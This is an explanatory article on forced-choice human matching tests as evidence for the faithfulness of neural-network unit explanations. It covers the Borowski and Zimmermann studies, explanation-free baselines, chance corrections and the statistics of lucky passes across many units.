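# Forced-choice human matching tests as evidence that explanations of model internals are faithful

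## What is a faithful explanation of a model's internals, and what does a matching test ask?

In a forced-choice matching test, a person looks at an explanation of one small part of a neural network, often a set of pictures that make that part respond strongly, and then picks from two or more new examples the one that belongs with them. In the first such study of the inner layers of an image network, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that people chose correctly 92% of the time when the explanation was a set of real photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Many readers take a score like that as evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does. Whether it is such evidence depends on what the experimenter asks and on where the right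 answer comes from.

A network turns an image or a text into numbers, layer by layer. A *unit* is any part of the network whose activity someone wants to explain. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one filter that an image network applies across the whole picture), or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). The unit's *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input. A *feature* is a pattern in the input, such as stripes or the word "blue", to which a unit supposedly responds. Much of the literature also calls the unit itself a "feature", which makes it easy to assume that every unit has a corresponding pattern.

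An *explanation* is whatever the person receives about the unit. The simplest kind is a handful of top-activating examples, the real inputs with the highest activations in a large collection. A synthetic image comes from an optimisation that adjusts pixels to push the activation as high as possible, under constraints that researchers add because the raw result looks like noise. A heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the response. A text label names the pattern in words. Large language models can have millions of units, far too many to label by hand, so a second language model writes the labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual procedure, in which the second model reads text that activates the unit, writes a description, and uses it to predict the unit's activations on other text. The label's score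 is the correlation between predicted and measured activations.

Some neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported a language-model neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, which means that a network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction will respond to only one thing.

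That account is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main function. He attributes most of the earlier evidence for superposition to weak tools and fixable architectural flaws. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this with measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the companion paper's sparsity figures all come from a single model, and that the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size. The outcome will determine which units are worth explaining, but researchers will have to check the explanations either way.

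### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its result. Their clearest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator attached to a model and trained on explanations that people wrote. It will produce reasons that sound right, but nothing ensures that those reasons reflect the model's computation. They worry that a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

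Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible from faithful explanations of a model's decisions, and the distinction applies to units with little change. Nine photographs of dogs make "dog detector" a plausible label for a channel, but the label is unfaithful if the channel responds to fur. The photographs look the same whether the channel responds to dogs or to fur.

Plausible explanations are also cheap. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods, SAEs among them, can yield plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, in which the usual statistics of the time "found" brain regions that predicted social emotions.)

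Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation, and for any method a determined critic can find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. For example, "responds to dogs" might be accurate for a unit's strongest activations and quite wrong for its middling ones.

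### Why ask people at all?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people's ratings measure plausibility instead. In their view, people who need a model explained to them don't understand it well enough to tell whether the explanation is faithful.

The opposing case starts with Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who define interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". By that definition, a description that no person can follow has failed, however accurate it may be. They also argue that, for a complex task, nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail. A person therefore has to look at the system's reasoning and judge whether it is sound, and an explanation that does not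 inform that person is no help. A formula cannot easily replace human judgement of explanations either. Borowski and colleagues cite a study in which measures of explanation quality computed without human judgement did not agree with people's rankings.

Both positions can be right, because there is more than one thing to ask of a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three tasks:

- In *binary forced choice*, people see two explanations and choose the one they find better.
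- In *forward simulation*, people see an explanation and an input, and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give some other output.

If a model decides on loans, for example, in the first task people compare two explanations of why it refused an applicant. In the second, they get an explanation and a new application, and predict the model's decision. In the third, they say what the refused applicant would have to change to get the loan.

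A matching test is a form of forward simulation in which people predict a unit's activation instead of the model's final output. They choose between new examples, and the model's activations determine which choice is right. Borowski and colleagues classify their own experiment as forward simulation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim do the same for an older relative of the matching test, the intruder test for topic models, in which people must spot the item that does not belong. These tasks measure *simulatability*, which is how well a person with the explanation can predict what the model, or a part of it, will do. Although a matching test is also a forced choice, it has little in common with the task Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice. In that task, people compare explanations for quality, and there is no right answer beyond their preference, so it measures plausibility almost by definition.

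A matching test avoids the main objection to human judges because it doesn't ask participants whether they like the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe forward simulation as a way to measure how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. They also state the underlying assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The matching test relies on a narrower assumption, that if a participant's rule picks the same examples as the unit does, it is the unit's rule. This assumption is doubtful when the test uses only a few examples.

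They give a hypothetical example of how a person can do well for the wrong reason. Suppose a heatmap highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the model when it is right, and their results will improve, even though none of the heatmaps accurately describe the model's reasoning.

A low score is also ambiguous. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Even an accurate explanation of a unit that represents such a concept might leave participants guessing, so the experimenter could not tell from a low score whether the explanation was wrong or the participants could not understand it.

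### One trial from start to finish

The following trial is invented, but it follows the procedure of Borowski and colleagues closely.

The unit is a channel in the middle of an image network. For each picture the channel gives a 14 by 14 grid of responses, one for each patch of the image, and the experimenter averages them into a single activation:

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{14}\sum_{j=1}^{14} a_{ij}(x)$$

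The experimenter runs 50,000 photographs through the network and ranks them by $a(x)$. Most have activations near zero. Photographs of a chain-link fence, a honeycomb, a fishing net, a tennis racket and similar objects have the highest activations, around 6. Photographs of cloudless skies, snowfields and bare walls have the lowest, around −2.

The experimenter takes ten photographs from each end. Nine from each end become the *reference examples*, which serve as the explanation. The remaining two are the *queries*, the new examples the participant must choose between. Here they are a waffle, with an activation of 5.7, and a seal on an ice floe, with an activation of −2.3. The seal is the *distractor*, the wrong option.

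The screen shows the strong references on one side, the weak ones on the other and the two queries in the middle. The participant has to say which query also activates the channel strongly. Borowski and colleagues described this to lay people as a question about a computer program's "favorite images", and those participants did about as well as people who knew the technology. Our participant notices the nets and fences, chooses the waffle and marks the choice "very confident". The waffle's activation of 5.7 is higher than the other query's −2.3, so the answer is correct and scores 1. The screen then shows the right answer, and the next trial uses another channel.

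A trial with two options, one of them right, and no way to abstain is a *two-alternative forced choice* (2AFC). If the participant gets 34 of 40 trials right, the score is 85%. *Nominal chance*, the score of blind guessing, is $1/k$ with $k$ options, so 50% here. A more demanding comparison is the *explanation-free baseline*: the score people reach on the same trials when the experimenter removes the references or makes them uninformative. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between the two:

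$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The participant never had to say what the pattern was. A participant who thought of it as "mesh", "lots of small holes" or "busy rather than blank" would choose the waffle and score the same point.

### Four things a match might show

Someone who cites the 85% as evidence about the channel might mean any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

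The weakest is *coherence*, which means that the reference examples share a pattern people can see. The nets and fences do, and a participant who recognizes the same pattern in a waffle shows that the experimenter did not just imagine it.

*Prediction* is the claim that the explanation lets people predict when the unit fires. The trial tests this on only one photograph from each end of the ranking. Someone who believes that the channel responds to mesh should also be able to predict how it responds to a street scene with a bit of railing in one corner, and most photographs are more like the street scene than the honeycomb.

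*Cause* is the claim that the named pattern makes the unit fire. Photographs full of mesh are also full of sharp, fine edges, and the channel may be responding to those. To separate the two, the experimenter needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input or to a unit to see what changes as a result. The experimenter could blur the fence until its edges are soft but the mesh is still visible, or swap the mesh for gravel.

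The strongest claim is *use*, that the unit affects the model's output in the way the explanation implies, for instance by helping the network recognise fences. To test this, the experimenter intervenes on the unit itself, setting the channel to zero and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising fences. Suppose it does not, because every connection from this channel to the next layer has a weight of zero. The channel still fires on mesh, the references still resemble one another and the participant still scores 85%, so coherence still holds. The claim about use is false, but the matching test could not have revealed this because it does not measure anything downstream of the channel.

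What a unit responds to can differ from what it contributes in working models too, not just in the extreme case of a completely disconnected channel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" to the output both when the text is about who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about an unrelated subject, the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Yet the automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name. Ronge and colleagues point out that SAE labels in general are based entirely on activations and are in principle independent of any influence on the model's behaviour.

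Several recent definitions therefore require both kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues say a neuron stands for the concept "blue" if it is strongly active on the word, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. The first two conditions are about predicting the neuron's activity, and the third is about whether the model uses it. Their scheme for evaluating interpretability methods scores causal validity and human interpretability separately, and counts user studies only towards human interpretability.

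## How is a two-choice matching experiment run, and how well do people do?

Borowski and colleagues built their matching test to help settle a dispute about synthetic images. By 2020 many researchers were using these images to interpret image networks, and some thought this was a rigorous way to study features. Sceptics objected that the images were made under constraints to look presentable, and that authors tended to hand-pick the ones they published. As far as Borowski and colleagues knew, nobody had measured whether the images help a person predict what a unit inside the network does. They included photographs only as a baseline for comparison with the synthetic images.

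### Building the trials

The network was Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, which earlier work on synthetic images had mostly used. It is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it has nine blocks of layers with four parallel branches each. For their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues drew one channel at random from every branch of every block, 36 in all, and added nine that looked especially easy to interpret. They sampled the whole network because they wanted to evaluate the explanation method in general.

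They ranked 50,000 photographs by each channel's average activation, as in the waffle example above. If everyone had seen the same top ten, one odd photograph could have decided a channel's score, so they planned to divide the 200 most extreme images at each end into ten bins of twenty and give each participant one image per bin, nine as references and one as the query. A coding error, which they report, shrank the pool to 110 images at each end, so the strong query always came from ranks 91 to 110, still within the top 0.25% of the photographs.

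The synthetic references came from a popular method published by Olah and colleagues in 2017. For each channel, it produced both strongly and weakly activating images, with an extra term in the optimisation to make them differ from one another. The strongly activating images excite a channel about ten times as much as the best photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation early, at the level a photograph reaches, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything. They used real photographs as queries in every condition, reasoning that people want explanations of what a network does with real inputs.

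Ten people took part in this first experiment, all familiar with networks of this kind. Each sat in a darkened room with their chin on a rest and completed 45 trials with photographs as references, 45 with synthetic images, and 45 with no references, as a baseline without explanations. All three conditions tested the same channels but used different queries. The numbers 1 to 3 appeared beside each query, and participants clicked one number to record both their choice and their confidence in it. There was no time limit, but the computer recorded how long each answer took. After every answer, a green frame marked the correct image.

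Participants began with practice trials. To check that they were still paying attention later, the experimenters mixed in *catch trials*, in which each query was a copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of the 180 catch trials.

### What people scored

Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no references. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and were much more often very confident. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

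The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to tell us how units behave on natural inputs. They also note that advocates of synthetic images often present it as a strength that these images don't depend on natural photographs, because this should let them isolate exactly what a unit is sensitive to. That defence is fair, but some of the ten-point gap may still come from the reference photographs looking more like the queries.

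Several participants had said that the weakly activating references were crucial, because if they could tell which query belonged with those, the other query had to be the right answer. A second experiment therefore varied whether people saw one reference or nine, and whether they saw only strong references or both strong and weak ones. It used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of them lay people. The table gives the scores for the displays with the most and the fewest references.

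| References on the screen | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% | not tested |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 65% | not tested |

People shown a single photograph choose correctly less than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This matters when reading papers on synthetic images, because researchers have often printed one picture per unit and left readers to draw conclusions from it.

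The score for synthetic images fell by ten points between the two experiments, although the display was the same. The error bars, about four points either way, are too small to account for the drop, but they reflect only the differences between participants. The choice of channels is a likelier cause than the inclusion of lay people, because lay people did about as well as experts (p = 0.44 for the difference). Borowski and colleagues had not expected that result. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the experts, but probably not a large one.

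Difficulty varied a good deal between channels. The easy ones seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the hard ones often had reference images with little in common. In the first experiment, only four of the ten participants chose correctly on one channel with synthetic references and on another with photographs. On both channels, nine of the ten chose correctly with the other kind of reference. A low score can therefore result from the reference images even when the unit is predictable. Some high scores were also puzzling, and Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

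### Easy on purpose

Nearly every choice in this design raises the score. The queries come from opposite ends of the ranking, the fullest display has 18 references, and feedback lets people improve as they go (lay participants in particular said it helped them find new strategies). Borowski and colleagues chose this design to approximate an upper bound on how helpful the explanations can be. The bound is only approximate because, for example, tuning the synthetic images to each layer might have raised the scores further.

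Because the conditions were so favourable, these scores are an upper bound, which is most useful when it is low. If people had scored 55% with synthetic images, there would have been little reason to keep using those images for this purpose. A score of 92% is harder to interpret. Borowski and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for queries with less extreme activations, and scores fell sharply when later experimenters used such queries.

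### Nine networks and a crowd

The first study compared kinds of explanation within one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same test to compare different networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network processes information internally. They call the share of correct answers for a unit its "interpretability score".

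There were two reasons to expect larger models to do better. Models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, which might mean they rely on features people recognise. A larger model also has more units, so it might have less need for superposition.

The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million from the web. The models included convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches. One network was trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it.

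From each model they took 84 units, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more of them. Thirty different people answered a trial on each unit. The standard error of a score $p$ from $n$ answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for $p = 0.8$ and $n = 30$ comes to about 0.07. The score of a single unit is therefore uncertain by some 14 points either way. The average for a model is much steadier. In a pilot, unit scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and at that spread the mean of 84 units has a standard error of less than 2. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points between models would matter in practice, and they chose the number of units to detect one of that size.

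Each participant answered 40 real trials, so every model needed 63 people for each kind of reference. No laboratory could easily supply so many, and the experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only workers from six mostly English-speaking countries could join, and only those with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They had to solve a set of practice trials before the real ones began. Afterwards the experimenters threw out anyone who

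- got more than one of five catch trials wrong,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500, or
- picked the image in the same position on more than 90% of trials.

They collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed every check. Another 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part, and about a third of all responses failed for other reasons. None of these checks depends on accuracy in the real trials, so they do not select directly for high scores. They do leave a more careful group than the original one, which suits a test of what people can do at their best. The released data cover 767 units.

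With photographs as references, all nine models scored around 80%, below the 92% in the laboratory, even though the nine included GoogLeNet. The two studies differed in their participants, setting and sample of units, so it is unclear which difference lowered the scores.

Scale made no visible difference. Most of the gaps between models were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people could match their units when the references were photographs.

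Synthetic images again helped less than photographs in all seven models for which the experimenters could make them. They found no sound method for the two vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that synthetic images might have been expected to help more because they should contain only what excites the unit, whereas photographs of birds leave open whether it responds to feathers or beaks. Synthetic images helped most in GoogLeNet and in the network trained to resist tampering, but even there photographs helped more.

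Two later papers qualify the comparison between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) cite scores of 83% for one of the convolutional networks and 80% for a vision transformer, and object that the two have different chance levels. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel extend the comparison from nine models to 835 by using an image-similarity program in place of people, and find that the better classifiers tended to score lower.

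Scores differed far more between units within one model than between models. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict a unit's score from its activations, using measures such as how rarely it fires and how tightly its response is concentrated in one part of the picture, but neither predicted the score. Testing every unit with people is also impractical, since they estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about 25,000 dollars.

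### What the authors claim for the test

Borowski and colleagues present their test as only one way to quantify how informative an explanation is. Zimmermann and colleagues make a stronger claim, arguing that the test closely mirrors what interpretability researchers do in practice, though they concede that the field has no gold standard and that another test might give other results.

The matching task resembles the first half of a researcher's work in finding out what a channel does. The researcher usually collects the photographs that activate the channel most strongly, perhaps with some synthetic images, and looks for what they share. The researcher must then put the pattern into words, without a pair of candidates of which one is bound to be right. Zimmermann and colleagues asked crowd workers which images go together, so that they didn't need to know what a network was or what the images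 stood for. The same group had already tried a task closer to the question of cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked people which of two patches, laid over an image, would change a unit's activation more.

Zimmermann and colleagues assume in their test that single units represent something, which is one side of the dispute over superposition. They argue that looking at units one at a time can't be entirely misguided, because people score well above 50%, but they accept that a network might still spread some of its features over many units.

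## What score can people reach without understanding the explanation?

People who learn nothing from an explanation often still score above the 50% they would get by guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues take 50% as the expected score for a completely opaque network, so comparing a score of 80% with that baseline can overstate how much people learned from the explanation. A reader needs three different base rates to judge a matching score.

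Nominal chance follows from the number of options, but the score people reach without the explanation depends on the pictures and the people, so an experimenter has to measure it. The remaining base rate is the share of explanations in the whole collection that are faithful, before a test filters any out. If most explanations in the collection are wrong, most of those that pass may be wrong too.

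### Answering without the passage

Matching tests need a baseline score for people who see no explanation, and educational testers faced a similar problem decades ago. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that college students scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without seeing the passages. The students who did best tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passage were also hard without it. The results therefore looked orderly even though the students had not read the passages. *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), a report from the testing organisation ETS, treats the effect as reasonably well established even for carefully built tests.

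Matching tests can go wrong in the same way, though they don't always. When Borowski and colleagues removed all the references, people scored close to 50%, so they could infer little from the queries alone. The researchers also repeated a few trials at the end of the session, and scores rose most in the condition without references. Many participants said they remembered the repeated trials, and the feedback had already shown them the answers.

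In other tasks people can do much better without help. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked people to study some of an image classifier's decisions and then predict its decisions on new images. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying. Those who didn't were still right 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the images and how much they had practised. The highest baselines came from a task with leaves, where a score of 80% with heatmaps would have been little evidence that the heatmaps helped. Another group got heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking, whether or not the classifier used it, and scored about as well as people with no heatmaps. Experimenters need such a group to find out whether people improve merely because they have something extra to look at.

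### Half an explanation

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues ran a similar control for the matching test itself. They used two of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had compared, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs show almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%.

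People scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (95% interval 51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials, 46 participants). Colin and colleagues attribute these scores to elimination. In one of their examples, the weak references make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, which is enough to choose the answer even though it is hard to say what the strong references have in common.

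The intervals treat every answer as independent, but each person gave 40 answers, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. That could matter for ViT-B/32, which is less than four points above chance, but it is unlikely to account for ResNet-50's ten-point margin.

An average baseline can also hide large differences between units. People would average 60% if they could solve every trial by elimination for one unit in five and had to guess for the rest. For that fifth, even a perfect matching score would be no evidence that anyone had understood the strong references. An experimenter would have to measure the baseline for each unit separately to find the ones affected.

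### Correcting the scores

In the original test ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and find that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23 above its own. (The 27 comes from rounding: in an earlier version of the paper Colin and colleagues give the ViT-B/32 baseline as 53%. With 53.6% the difference is 26.4.)

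Subtraction is only one way to correct a score. Suppose the strong references give a person the answer on a share $k$ of the trials, and on the others the person falls back on elimination and is right with probability $b$. The observed score $p$ is then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}$$

Researchers who study perception often use this formula to correct for guessing, with nominal chance as $b$. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, apply it to people identifying letters in clutter. With two options and pure guessing, $b$ is 50% and the formula becomes $2p-1$, the form that *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* uses. This lowers a score of 92% to 84%. With the measured baselines instead of 50%, the two networks' corrected scores are nearly equal.

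| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, $p$ | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline, $b$ | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, $p-b$ | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Ratio, $p/b$ | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Rescaled, $(p-b)/(1-b)$ | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The ratios and the rescaled scores are this reference's own arithmetic on the published numbers; Colin and colleagues do not report them.

The corrections disagree because the networks leave different amounts of room for improvement. The strong references could add at most 40 points to the baseline on ResNet-50 and 46.4 on ViT-B/32. The difference is the number of extra trials people got right. The rescaled score is the share of would-be errors that the strong references prevented, which seems the fairer comparison when the baselines differ. A high baseline also limits ratios. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* divides scores by the baseline, but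 on the leaf task, where people without heatmaps averaged about 75%, a perfect score would give a ratio of only 1.33.

Rescaling has a weakness too, because it assumes that people either know the answer or fall back on something unrelated. Kurzawski and colleagues point out that the usual argument for the formula makes sense for yes/no questions but not for identification. They use the formula anyway because it makes studies with different numbers of options comparable. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, traces the assumption to high-threshold theory and contrasts it with signal detection theory, in which evidence comes in degrees and a person in a two-choice trial picks the option with more of it. If the strong and weak references supply independent, graded evidence, the weak ones add little once the strong ones are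 on the screen. Without the weak references, the scores would be about 82% and 80% (again this report's own arithmetic), and ResNet-50 would be ahead after all.

None of these gaps is large compared with the noise. Each original score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so a difference of three points either way could easily be due to chance. The control experiment is good evidence that 50% is the wrong baseline for ResNet-50, but poor evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

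### Do the least-activating images count as explanation?

A defender of the matching test could object that the weak references are part of the explanation. Participants have to say which query activates the unit more, and knowing what activates it least helps them do that. People who work by elimination are then using the explanation as the experimenters intended. On this view, 60% is the score with half an explanation, and the true baseline without an explanation is the score Borowski and colleagues measured with no references.

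The objection is sound if the claim is only that people can tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. But researchers mostly use top-activating images to say what a unit detects, and a participant who just rules out the corn has not learned what the unit detects.

The bottom of the ranking also matters less because Borowski and colleagues measured activations just before a ReLU, a step that turns every negative value into zero. An image patch with a response of −0.1 and one with −2.3 both reach the next layer as zero. Much of the difference between the least-activating pictures and those that simply fail to activate the unit is therefore lost before the next layer. A participant who rejects the seal on the ice floe because the weak references are all snowy may have learned something true about the measured activation, but the network discards that value.

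An experimenter making a claim about the strong references can leave the weak ones off the screen, as Borowski and colleagues did in part of their second experiment.

### Clicking and naming instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues prefer to drop the forced choice, which leaves participants no distractor to eliminate. In their main experiment, people see an explanation of one unit, consisting of a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. In one task, they click where they think the unit responds in a new photograph. In the other, they describe in their own words what the unit responds to and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

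The units are SAE directions from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are *foundation models*, which developers train broadly so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. To compare similar units across the networks, Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and picked the three units in each network that mattered most to classifying each photograph. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

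They score a click by where the chosen pixel ranks within the new photograph's heatmap. Let $r$ be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $m$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{r}{m} & \text{if } r < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{r-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a click on an average spot scores 0.5 and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. In the earlier version of the paper Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks would also average 0.5. In fact they average $0.75 - 0.5m$, which equals 0.5 only when the average value lies exactly in the middle of the ranking. If a unit responds in one small spot, most pixels lie below the average. With $m$ at 0.7, for example, random clicking scores 0.40. Nominal chance therefore still varies from unit to unit, though it is lowest for the sharply focused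 units, on which people turned out to do best.

The descriptions get two scores. The first, computed by an image-and-text model, is the similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the unit responds most. Colin and colleagues call this score "plausibility", but it is closer to a measure of fit. It ranges from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong unit's photographs average 0.19. The second score is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

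| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (× 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between people | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models are about the size of ViT-B but did worse on every measure except confidence. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B stayed on top, but ViT-S lost its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

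People's confidence was a poor predictor of these results. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on fit. An experimenter who only asked people whether they understood the units would have picked DINOv2 as the most interpretable of the six models.

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the networks that go with high scores. Networks whose units respond in small, well-defined areas did better (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores), as did those that group objects into broad categories much as people do (0.84). The researchers conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a network is, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations with accuracy at classifying images and at outlining objects are all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and in a sample this small even a fairly strong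 relationship can fail to reach significance.

Free answers remove the distractor but still need a baseline. Every unit in this experiment mattered to the classification of some photograph, so many of them probably respond to the main object in it. A person could click on that object without looking at the explanation. The instructions warned participants that the unit might respond to something else, but Colin and colleagues report no click scores from people who had not seen the explanation. The measure of fit has a different limitation, because it compares a description with the same nine photographs the person had just seen. A good fit is therefore evidence only of coherence, while an accurate click on a new photograph is evidence that the person can predict where the unit responds, though not whether it does.

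### Luck across many units

The click experiment rates whole networks. Each network had 1,677 click trials spread over 545 to 1,305 units, or about one to three answers per unit on average. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that adding units made a network's average more stable than adding answers per unit did. But a list of interpretable units requires a verdict on each one, and with so few answers per unit, lucky guesses become a serious problem.

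Say a unit passes if people get at least 8 of 10 two-choice trials right. Someone who guesses every time will manage this with probability

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%$$

Among 1,000 units that nobody understands, about 55 would still pass, enough to fill an impressive gallery of examples, even though the error rate may seem tolerable for a single unit. The number that pass depends heavily on how often people choose correctly without understanding the unit.

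| Chance of a right answer without understanding | Units passing out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | 0.4 |
| 50% (two options) | 55 |
| 53.6% (the ViT-B/32 baseline) | 85 |
| 60.0% (the ResNet-50 baseline) | 167 |

Adding two more options cuts the number of lucky passes by a factor of more than 100. Another remedy is to retest the 55 that passed on new trials, where only about 3 would pass again by luck. Borowski and colleagues had ten answers per channel for each kind of reference, photographs and synthetic images. They describe a channel as relatively easy when at least eight answers were right with each kind. Guessing would produce that result on about 0.3% of channels, so with 45 channels luck is an unlikely explanation.

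Statisticians usually deal with the problem by setting a stricter threshold. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 units, the threshold becomes 0.005%, which ten two-choice trials can never meet because guessing produces a perfect score about once in 1,000 times. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 answers per unit, and at least 26 would have to be right to meet this threshold. They used a related correction, Holm's, when they compared their nine networks with one another. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the units that pass.

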